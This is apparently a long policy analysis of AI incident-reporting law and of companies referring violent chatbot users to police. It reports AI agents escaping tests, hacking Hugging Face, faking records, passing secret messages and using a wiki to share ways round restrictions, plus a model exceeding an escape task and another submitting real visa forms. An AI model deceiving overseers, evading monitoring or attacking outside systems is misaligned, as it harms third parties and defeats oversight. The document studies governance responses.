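The best recent argument for referrals is a case in Florida. From March 2026, Darren Zhou repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, according to *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to local police in May. The police identified the woman and learned that Zhou had been sending her disturbing anonymous texts since the breakup. He pleaded guilty in August and got eight years' probation.

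The chat log and the texts made each other more credible, and the police could connect them because Zhou had given enough detail to identify a victim. OpenAI had no legal duty to make that referral.

Other cases are harder to classify. In April a French police tactical unit arrested a man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that officers found no weapon and prosecutors dropped the case, but that the man had a psychiatric history and was hospitalized involuntarily. The arrest might have been a frightening result of a false alarm, or it might have brought care to someone who needed it.

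Anthropic's referrals have also had mixed results. The company told the San Francisco police about a user who threatened its chief executive in August and claimed to have bought a rifle, but police made no arrest. In September it reported a Florida woman who had written to Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office and who allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day. Police charged her with a felony, though she described the conversation as a diary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

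The Florida law covers threats made in any way that lets another person view them. Courts would have to decide whether that includes words typed only to a chatbot. If it does, a company can report someone to prevent an attack, and the state can then punish that person for what the report contains, even if no attack was ever going to happen. Cheon and colleagues suggest requiring a judge's approval before a referred conversation can be used to punish the user for the conversation itself. Evidence of other crimes would go through the ordinary process. This seems a sensible addition to any compulsory reporting scheme, since it would make false alarms less damaging without making real attacks harder to stop.

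A legal duty to report may also harm people who never come into contact with the police. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh write that over a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and argue that people speak candidly partly because no human is listening. The evidence that reporting would silence them is indirect. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance. If chatbot users reacted similarly, some people with violent thoughts would stop mentioning them, and companies would lose the warning signs they were supposed to pass on to the police.

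False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warns that biased training data could lead detectors to flag minority groups disproportionately, TechCentral.ie reports.

### Are AI companies like banks?

Supporters of a duty to report often cite banks as an example. In Canada, banks report suspicious transactions to the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre (FINTRAC), which decides what to pass on to law enforcement.

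A bank usually knows who its customer is, where the money came from and where it went. It still has to judge what counts as "suspicious", so the trigger for reporting is vaguer than the comparison suggests, but it is judging a transfer that someone has made or tried to make. A chatbot company has to judge whether a user will act on their words, and it may know that user only by an email address.

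Banks have an obvious reason to report too much, since they can be penalized for missing a report but lose little by filing an unnecessary one. Neither Giansante nor Diab gives figures on how often banks overreport, so the analogy can't show that compulsory reporting works well. It does show that overreporting is less harmful when reports go first to an analyst, because a customer may never hear about a needless report. The banking model therefore supports putting someone between the companies and the police more than it supports a duty to call the police directly.

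### Are they like therapists?

The duty of American therapists goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1970s case. A patient named Prosenjit Poddar told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later did. California's Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person.

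*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts that the doctors in *Tarasoff* had told the campus police about Poddar. Officers found him rational, made him promise to stay away from the intended victim and let him go. So a police referral failed in the case that established the duty to warn. Californian therapists now meet their duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the police and the intended victim. An AI company often couldn't notify the victim, because many users who write about violence don't name a target.

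Therapists know far more about a patient than a chatbot company knows about a user. They have met the patient, can ask another question, are trained, and could lose their licence. Even so, Lior notes that it is hard to show that psychotherapists can predict violence accurately. The trigger for therapists is fairly narrow because it concerns a serious danger to someone identifiable, but applying it still depends on an unreliable judgement.

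American legislatures and courts disagree about whether the law should require even therapists to act on a patient's threat. By Lior's count, 29 states impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 let therapists disclose a threat without requiring it, and four have no rule. If 21 states do not require a trained professional who knows the patient to act, it is hard to argue that a duty for chatbot reviewers follows from settled principle.

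Lior still favours a narrow duty for AI companies. She argues that a therapist who reports a patient breaks a strong promise of confidentiality, whereas technology companies promise much less. Her description of the law is accurate, but weak privacy protection is a poor reason to weaken privacy further, particularly if users believe the conversation is private. Lior gives no figures on how often therapists warn needlessly, but she expects many false positives if AI companies take on the task, because they have so many users and people write so much about violence.

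### Are they like companies that find child abuse images?

American providers already have one legal duty to report. When a company learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service, it must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards reports to law enforcement. Van Dort proposes this law as a model for violent threats and notes that fines reach $850,000 for the largest providers and are higher for repeat violations.

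The trigger is the clearest of the three because the material itself is illegal. A reviewer usually doesn't have to predict anything or know much about the person who uploaded it. With a violent story, the reviewer has to judge whether the writer means it.

Yet even this system has trouble with volume. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 Stanford study that found that reports had quality problems and law enforcement was overloaded. OpenAI alone made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. A duty to report violent talk would have a much vaguer trigger, so the reports would probably be no better.

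Lior worries that a duty to report known threats would encourage AI companies to stop monitoring, since they would not have to report what they never found. The law on child abuse images also applies only when a company actually knows about the material, and it does not require anyone to search. OpenAI's reports suggest that companies may keep looking anyway. But no company wants child abuse images on its servers, while violent conversations are mostly lawful and looking for them annoys customers, so companies have less reason to look for threats.

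Companies can also design their products so that they can't see what users say. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it cannot read users' conversations with its AI. This protects privacy but leaves Meta with almost nothing to refer to the police. A heavy reporting duty would give other companies another reason to do the same.

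### Should experts see cases before the police do?

Several people have proposed putting a body of threat-assessment experts between AI companies and the police. Van Dort suggests a tipline modelled on NCMEC's, where experts would decide which cases go further. Canada's AI minister and OpenAI's chief executive reportedly discussed a similar arrangement, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations.

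An outside body would have no product to protect, which matters when the most alarming transcripts also show a chatbot behaving badly. It could notice that a user banned by one company had moved to another. If the police told it what they found, it could also work out how many referrals were false alarms, a figure no company has published.

Much depends on whether companies hand cases over before or after reviewing them. Van Dort would have them send everything their algorithms flag as a serious threat. In the invented example, that would mean half a million cases, which would take nearly 900 full-time experts to review at three hours each. It would also give half a million private conversations, almost all harmless, to a body with close ties to the state. If companies sent only the 5,450 or so cases that remained after their own review, about ten experts would be enough, but the body would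 never see the cases that company reviewers had wrongly dismissed.

Diab accepts that a screening body could reduce overreporting and make somebody clearly accountable. He objects that it would still depend on companies scanning private conversations, and that its experts would still be reading fragments. The first objection is weaker while companies scan conversations anyway. The second is serious because experts who see only the chat log may judge it better than OpenAI's staff did, but they would not have known about the guns or the hospital stays in Tumbler Ridge. They would need access to police and health records to know about those, and a body that could combine such records with private conversations would need very strict limits on what it kept and who could ask for it.

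A screening body with that access, a small caseload and a duty to delete harmless cases quickly seems better than letting a company decide alone or sending large numbers of reports to local police. In an emergency, such as when someone says they are on their way to a school with a gun, the company should call the police first and tell the screening body afterwards.

### What a narrow duty could look like

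Cheon and colleagues offer the most detailed threshold for reporting a user to the police. A human must conclude, from facts in the conversation, that someone's life or physical safety is at serious risk. Normally the danger must also be imminent and the target identifiable, but a user who has made concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location, can be reported even if they have named no date or victim. They propose this test mainly as a limit on voluntary referrals, but a legislature could use it for compulsory ones.

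This would cover attackers who plan over a long period, whom a strict imminence rule misses, without covering everyone who writes something disturbing. It might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account, since public descriptions of that account mention scenarios but no preparations. The second account would probably have qualified because it included practical work on weapons, but no reviewer knew it existed. Van Dort concedes that a mandatory law may not resolve cases like this one.

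The penalty matters as much as the threshold. Fining a company whenever an unreported user hurts someone would push it towards reporting everybody. Geist suggests judging a company by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and a law could impose Eby's "clear consequences" on companies that fail that test. A company would face a fine for ignoring its reviewers or keeping no record of its reasons, but not for an honest judgement that turned out to be wrong.

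Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each major provider, with help from police and mental-health experts. His model is the assurances OpenAI gave Canada in early March, which by his account included a second look at old cases. Negotiated standards would be quicker to put in place than legislation and easier to correct. But OpenAI had yet to provide its plan for carrying out its commitments when Giansante wrote in late May, and a government can do little about such a delay except complain if the standard is voluntary.

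Owen (2026), in *Four things to watch out for in the Online Harms Act 2.0*, suggests a different requirement, under which companies would tell a regulator when their systems flagged something, what threshold they applied and when they decided not to act, without handing over the private conversations. OpenAI would then have had to disclose in 2025 that its staff had considered a referral and leaders had decided against it. That disclosure alone would not have led to a police visit, but a regulator could have asked OpenAI to explain its decision while there was still time to change it.

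## Why did US state reporting laws not cover the AI break-outs of 2026?

American law lets companies decide which users to report, but California has required AI developers to report some model incidents since January 2026. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face six months later, state officials concluded that the requirement did not apply. Most of the law's wording supports them, though one part of the definition of a reportable incident is less clear than they suggested. An earlier draft of the law would probably have covered the hack.

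### What California requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

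*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use.

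Only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law classes as "large". The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so one that failed to report could break the law and owe nothing under that clause.

### Four kinds of incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run a copy of it. OpenAI's agents copied private code from Hugging Face, but no public account mentions the weights of a frontier model, and nobody was injured.

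The injury requirement is strange because stolen weights are dangerous mainly because of what the thief might do with them later. A foreign government could steal a company's best model, and the company would have nothing to report under this heading until somebody got hurt. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a slightly wider definition, which also includes weight thefts that damage property.

A developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized. The definition largely fits how the Hugging Face hack happened, since it includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. But the risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and the hack fell far short of either threshold.

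The list also includes loss of control, and hundreds of agents leaving their test environment to attack another company is a clear example. But loss of control, too, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The remaining kind of incident, deception, is the only one that a developer must report even if nobody has come to harm. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked some of their own records, which looks a lot like deceiving OpenAI. However, the law also requires that the deception happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and that it demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

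### Did the hack happen in an exempt test?

The law's exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply to OpenAI's test, although KQED reported in July that the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation. The exclusion covers only deception, and only when the developer designed the test to bring out deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well agents could break into assigned pieces of software, not to find out whether they would hide things from OpenAI.

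Some exclusion is justified, because if developers had to report every escape that a test called for, the state would mostly receive reports of routine testing. In an April test described by KQED, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos was told to escape from a sealed-off system and contact the researcher who had set the task. It succeeded, but then went beyond the task and built a route to the wider internet. SB 53 contains no guidance on models that do more than a test calls for.

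The condition about catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle. The hack arguably met it, since hundreds of agents had cooperated on an attack that nobody ordered, and agents that can attack Hugging Face might also attack a bank. One could also argue that the episode showed little about the risk from models in ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The law doesn't specify how large an increase in risk is "material" or what to compare it with, and the developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met.

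The same problem arises with the German wiki, which OpenAI's agents used to share ways of getting round the company's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. This is arguably deception, but it is not obvious how vandalising a programmers' wiki could lead to a billion dollars of damage. Whether a developer would report it depends on whether it treats small misbehaviour as a warning or looks only at the immediate consequences.

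Other American disclosure laws did not fill the gap. CNA explains that every state has a data breach law, and that federal securities rules give public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident they consider material to investors. These laws mainly require disclosure by the company whose systems or data were breached, which in this case was Hugging Face, not the company that lost control of the agents.

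### "Did not meet the threshold"

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

The evidence most relevant to the law's deception test, that agents had faked their records, became public only 16 days later, when OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports. The office may have known more privately, but under SB 53 the state receives a developer's evidence only if the developer decides to report.

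A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and a law that did so would overwhelm the office with reports of stolen passwords and phishing emails. But the spokesperson's statement doesn't explain why this incident should not be reportable.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She added that when the law passed, no frontier company had reached its thresholds for an incident report. If she is right, legislators wrote the reporting requirement before the danger it addressed existed, which may be why nobody noticed how much it left out.

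*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already raised the same doubt about compliance. It pointed out that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### How the threshold rose

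California nearly had a much stronger law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut down their models. Eight of California's members of Congress objected that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that regulation should rest on evidence about how AI was developing. That was reasonable, but it was a poor reason to go without incident reporting, which is one of the cheaper ways to collect such evidence.

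Wiener tried again with SB 53. The draft that a committee considered in July 2025 had a much lower reporting threshold than the final law. The table compares the two, using the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the draft. The last column is an interpretation of how the draft would have applied to the Hugging Face hack.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Law as passed | Hack covered by the draft? |
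|---|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | Any unauthorised case | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to "rights in money or property" | Death or bodily injury | Arguably |
| Deceiving the developer | Any case outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably |

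Under the draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack to the attorney general, who was to receive reports at that stage of the drafting. It could not have declined on the grounds that nobody was injured or that the deception revealed no catastrophic risk.

By July 20, 2026, a report would have added little, since OpenAI made a public disclosure the next day. A report in the spring could have mattered far more. Around May 26, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents were using a secret message board and reaching the internet. If OpenAI had recognised this as deception, a 15-day deadline would have expired on about June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may well not have recognised it, given how poorly warnings were passed on inside the company, but a legal deadline would at least have given it a reason to pass them on.

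Legislators narrowed the bill in early September 2025 to answer its opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis. They limited some kinds of incident to those that result in actual harm. They also made several other cuts:

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- the attorney general's power to make rules about which developers the law covers
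- a maximum penalty of $10 million, which became $1 million
- whistleblower protection for contractors

The Hugging Face hack was not reportable under SB 53 because of the changes to the four definitions, which take up only a few words of the statute. Neither the audits nor the fines, which critics of the law often bring up, would have made it reportable. The audits would still have been more than three years away, and a bigger fine would not have mattered when the company had no duty to report. The attorney general's rule-making power would not have helped either, because it covered who had to report, not what they had to report.

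Wiener may not have been able to get more into the law. He had already lost one bill to a veto, and he told KQED in July 2026 that he and the governor had worked hard on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". He still considered the law strong at that point.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the hack?

By September 2026, Wiener was calling the veto a mistake. He told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack, because the bill gave the state several ways to act.

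The claim is plausible because, according to the committee, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties for developers whose models damaged or stole property, not only for those whose models hurt people, and OpenAI's agents had copied another company's private code. The attorney general could also have asked for unredacted copies of a developer's safety records. California would therefore have had more ways to respond, although being able to penalise a developer after a hack doesn't ensure that the state hears about it promptly. A former OpenAI employee made the more modest claim that SB 1047 would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

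Newsom's office replied that such criticism ignored SB 53, which the governor had signed and which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law was the first of its kind in the country, but its update procedure is narrower than the reply suggests. Every year from 2027, the state's technology department recommends changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The procedure doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so changing the reporting threshold takes a new bill.

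### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 will both require incident reports from the start of 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. But the definitions are similar to California's, and Fischer and Presta found that no break-out has clearly met any of them. If both laws had been in force in July, OpenAI might well not have had to report to New York or Illinois, just as it did not have to report to California.

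Illinois's SB 315 includes a requirement for outside safety auditors, which California dropped. It was the first American law to include one, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor might find an incident that a developer had wrongly treated as too minor to report, if the audit covers decisions about what to report.

The three laws have defenders, including the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues, argues that a law like SB 53 should first produce evidence about the risks, because acting early could lock in bad policies and acting late could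 leave people exposed.

That argument supports a low reporting threshold, because a government that wants evidence before it regulates should want reports of near misses. SB 53 excludes nearly all of them. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

State laws also don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence developers must keep, as LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. SB 53 requires developers to keep some material for five years, but this covers only the passages they redact from documents they publish. Its reporting rules don't require them to preserve an agent's logs. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators could study the agents' transcripts and messages only because OpenAI had kept them and chose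 to share them.

### Proposals to lower California's threshold

OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 on August 22, a month after disclosing its part in the hack. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

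OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Engadget mistakenly says the bill was SB 53 and calls OpenAI's August statement a reversal. In 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones, but the letter did not name SB 53, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente con Hugging* (2026). Diario TI reasonably describes the August statement as a change of emphasis.

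The proposal would help companies notice incidents, but the passage Engadget quotes is about monitoring and doesn't mention reporting the results to the state. Its description of a serious incident would fit the Hugging Face hack and probably the Medicare breach. It would not obviously fit the German wiki case, which OpenAI had decided not to disclose, because anyone could edit the wiki and it held nothing confidential.

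California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he is seeking civil penalties. He also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to report under SB 53, as one would expect after the state had said the duty did not apply.

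Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, before he sued. His complaint says the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which relies on CyberScoop for the quotation. OpenAI says it has been transparent, has notified the affected organisations, and is being singled out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has tested either account. California was using a subpoena and a nuisance claim to ask about 80 incidents. With a broader reporting law, it might have received at least a basic description of each one.

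Newsom has also changed course. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting plan, released two months later, would widen the reporting duty and cut the ordinary deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) adds that the wider duty would include cases like the Hugging Face hack.

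Much of the rest of the plan would bring back measures that California rejected or removed in 2024 and 2025. The plan would require independent testing, protect contractors who blow the whistle, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. California already has two AI auditing laws, which Newsom signed in September. They create standards and a registry for auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

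The new definition matters more for reporting than the new 48-hour deadline. If legislators added "loss of control" to the law but kept the words "causing death or bodily injury", developers would have to report almost nothing. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, when they return to Sacramento. California has elected a new governor, Xavier Becerra, who will probably decide whether to sign or veto any bill they pass.

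### What Washington might do

Congress could make California's choice irrelevant. On June 2, less than six weeks before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and stop states from making their own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes this as "reverse federalism". A single national rule would be simpler for developers and cover those in the other 47 states. But if Congress had copied the state thresholds as they stood in June, the federal law would not have covered the hack either, and California could not have fixed the problem by itself.

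The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would also override state rules on incident reporting, transparency and outside audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the sponsor's summary lists all three state laws among those the bill would override. The bill would not override general law, so a nuisance suit like Bonta's could presumably still go ahead.

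The main concern in the post is that nothing in the bill ties the ban on state rules to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban could survive, leaving developers with fewer obligations than they have today. The post suggests adding one sentence to make the ban lapse if the duties do, and there seems to be no good argument against this.

Another federal bill addresses the gap in SB 53 more directly. CNA, which does not name the bill, reports that it would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Companies would have to report such behaviour even if it had harmed no one, so OpenAI might have had something to report in May.

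The White House has meanwhile started asking for reports without a new law. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form had found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the administration's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned a Pentagon official to design a process. Federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

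The task force's call to report "immediately" is stricter than any state's deadline, and the visa applications would have fallen far short of SB 53's threshold. But the task force's statement does not create a statutory duty, so a developer that ignored it would not face a fine under SB 53.

Federal guidance can become binding in California in one way. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules, if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that opts for the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks state law. But developers would have little reason to opt for a stricter federal standard while they can keep using California's.

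A binding federal duty to report may be more likely after November's elections. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win supermajorities, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls. Supporters may need them, because President Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto a bill. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. If they all voted to override a veto, they would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

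## What can the EU's AI Office and Canada's proposed regulator check?

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from a developer that has reported nothing, whereas California's emergency office hears about a model incident only if the developer decides that it meets the state's definition. The Commission can fine a developer that gives a misleading answer. Canada's Bill C-34 would set up a regulator with broadly similar powers over social media and chatbots. The AI Office deals mainly with what models do, while the Canadian regulator would deal mainly with harm to chatbot users and to people they might hurt.

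### The duty in Article 55

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires these companies to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incident and possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

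The duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025. But *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026. Nobody could therefore enforce OpenAI's duty to report when its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

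- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Many of these terms are vague or undefined in the Act, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted broad industry criticism of them well before the hacks of 2026.

The definition fits the Hugging Face hack poorly. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, compares the hack with each of the four outcomes. Nobody was hurt, EU law does not treat Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and no public evidence points to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining outcome is harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. Read literally, the law may not have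 required OpenAI to report anything.

This is partly because legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use, and then reused it without adapting it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. Those models can go into many different systems.

### How the Commission widened the definition

The Commission has tried to fix this without changing the law. Its guidelines say that serious incidents also include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". These could include attacks on a model, such as the theft of its weights, and the guidelines also give the example of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment. Herbosch reasonably infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target.

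The code of practice for general-purpose models has similar wording. The code is a voluntary rulebook that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. It staggers its reporting deadlines by severity, as Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, notes. Measure 9.3 of the code sets these limits for a first report:

| Outcome | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
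| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must update the office at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

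Five days is a third of the time California allows. The shorter deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. It could have mattered more in the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had written up that case by August 12, so if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by August 17, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian government.

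Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. Herbosch argues that judges should follow them anyway, because EU courts interpret a provision in light of its purpose, and incident reporting exists so that regulators learn about dangers only the companies can see. This argument is persuasive about what the law ought to mean, but a company facing a large fine could reasonably reply that legislators defined the term and the Commission can't broaden it by publishing guidelines.

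The code also doesn't cover every company. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules. Meta, whose models also got into outside organisations' systems, has not signed, so it could rely on the Act's narrower wording more easily than the others.

### Does the Act cover models in testing?

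The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development of models not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about how this applies to a model that escapes from a test and attacks a real company. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also raise this problem. OpenAI has said that an internal model never meant for release did most of the hacking.

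A Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act starts to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

This works well enough for reporting, because a company can only report an escape after it has happened. It works less well if the Commission wants to punish a developer for a badly built sandbox, because the developer built it during the testing that the Commission says it leaves alone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the Commission's thinking, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission may hope to avoid the problem this way.

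Herbosch reaches the same result by a different route. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, became publicly available on July 9, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The Act covers incidents even if a model contributed to them only indirectly, so Sol's part in the attack could trigger the duty to report. The report would also have to describe the internal model, because an account that left out the main attacker would hardly be "relevant information".

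That argument depends on a coincidence of dates. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI could have made a much stronger case that it had no obligations to the AI Office. The Medicare breach is close to that scenario, because the model was unreleased and the breach had no obvious effect on the EU market. Herbosch would like the duty to cover purely internal models when they have a substantial effect inside the EU, but is unsure whether the Act can be read that broadly. Even that rule might not cover the Medicare breach.

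### What OpenAI told Brussels

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on July 31 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told them about their incidents before going public. This compares well with California, where officials decided that no report was due. The Act also lets the EU share such information with American regulators.

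OpenAI's other reports are harder to assess. Reuters and outside researchers exposed the takeover of the German wiki, and three days later, on September 7, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If it arrived in the summer, the reporting duty worked without the public knowing. But if OpenAI filed it that weekend, the AI Office learned about the incident from journalists or at about the same time as their readers.

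In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems with hundreds of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Herbosch writes that OpenAI did not report the incident. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach.

A sensible threshold that included the wiki would probably also include RubyGems, because packages that steal passwords are closer to a "serious cybersecurity breach" than unwanted edits on a site for programmers. OpenAI decided what to report. It may have reported the wiki because the site was German or because the press had found it, or it may have learned of the two incidents at different times.

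### The Commission's powers

The AI Office can use several powers on the Commission's behalf, whether or not a company has filed a report:

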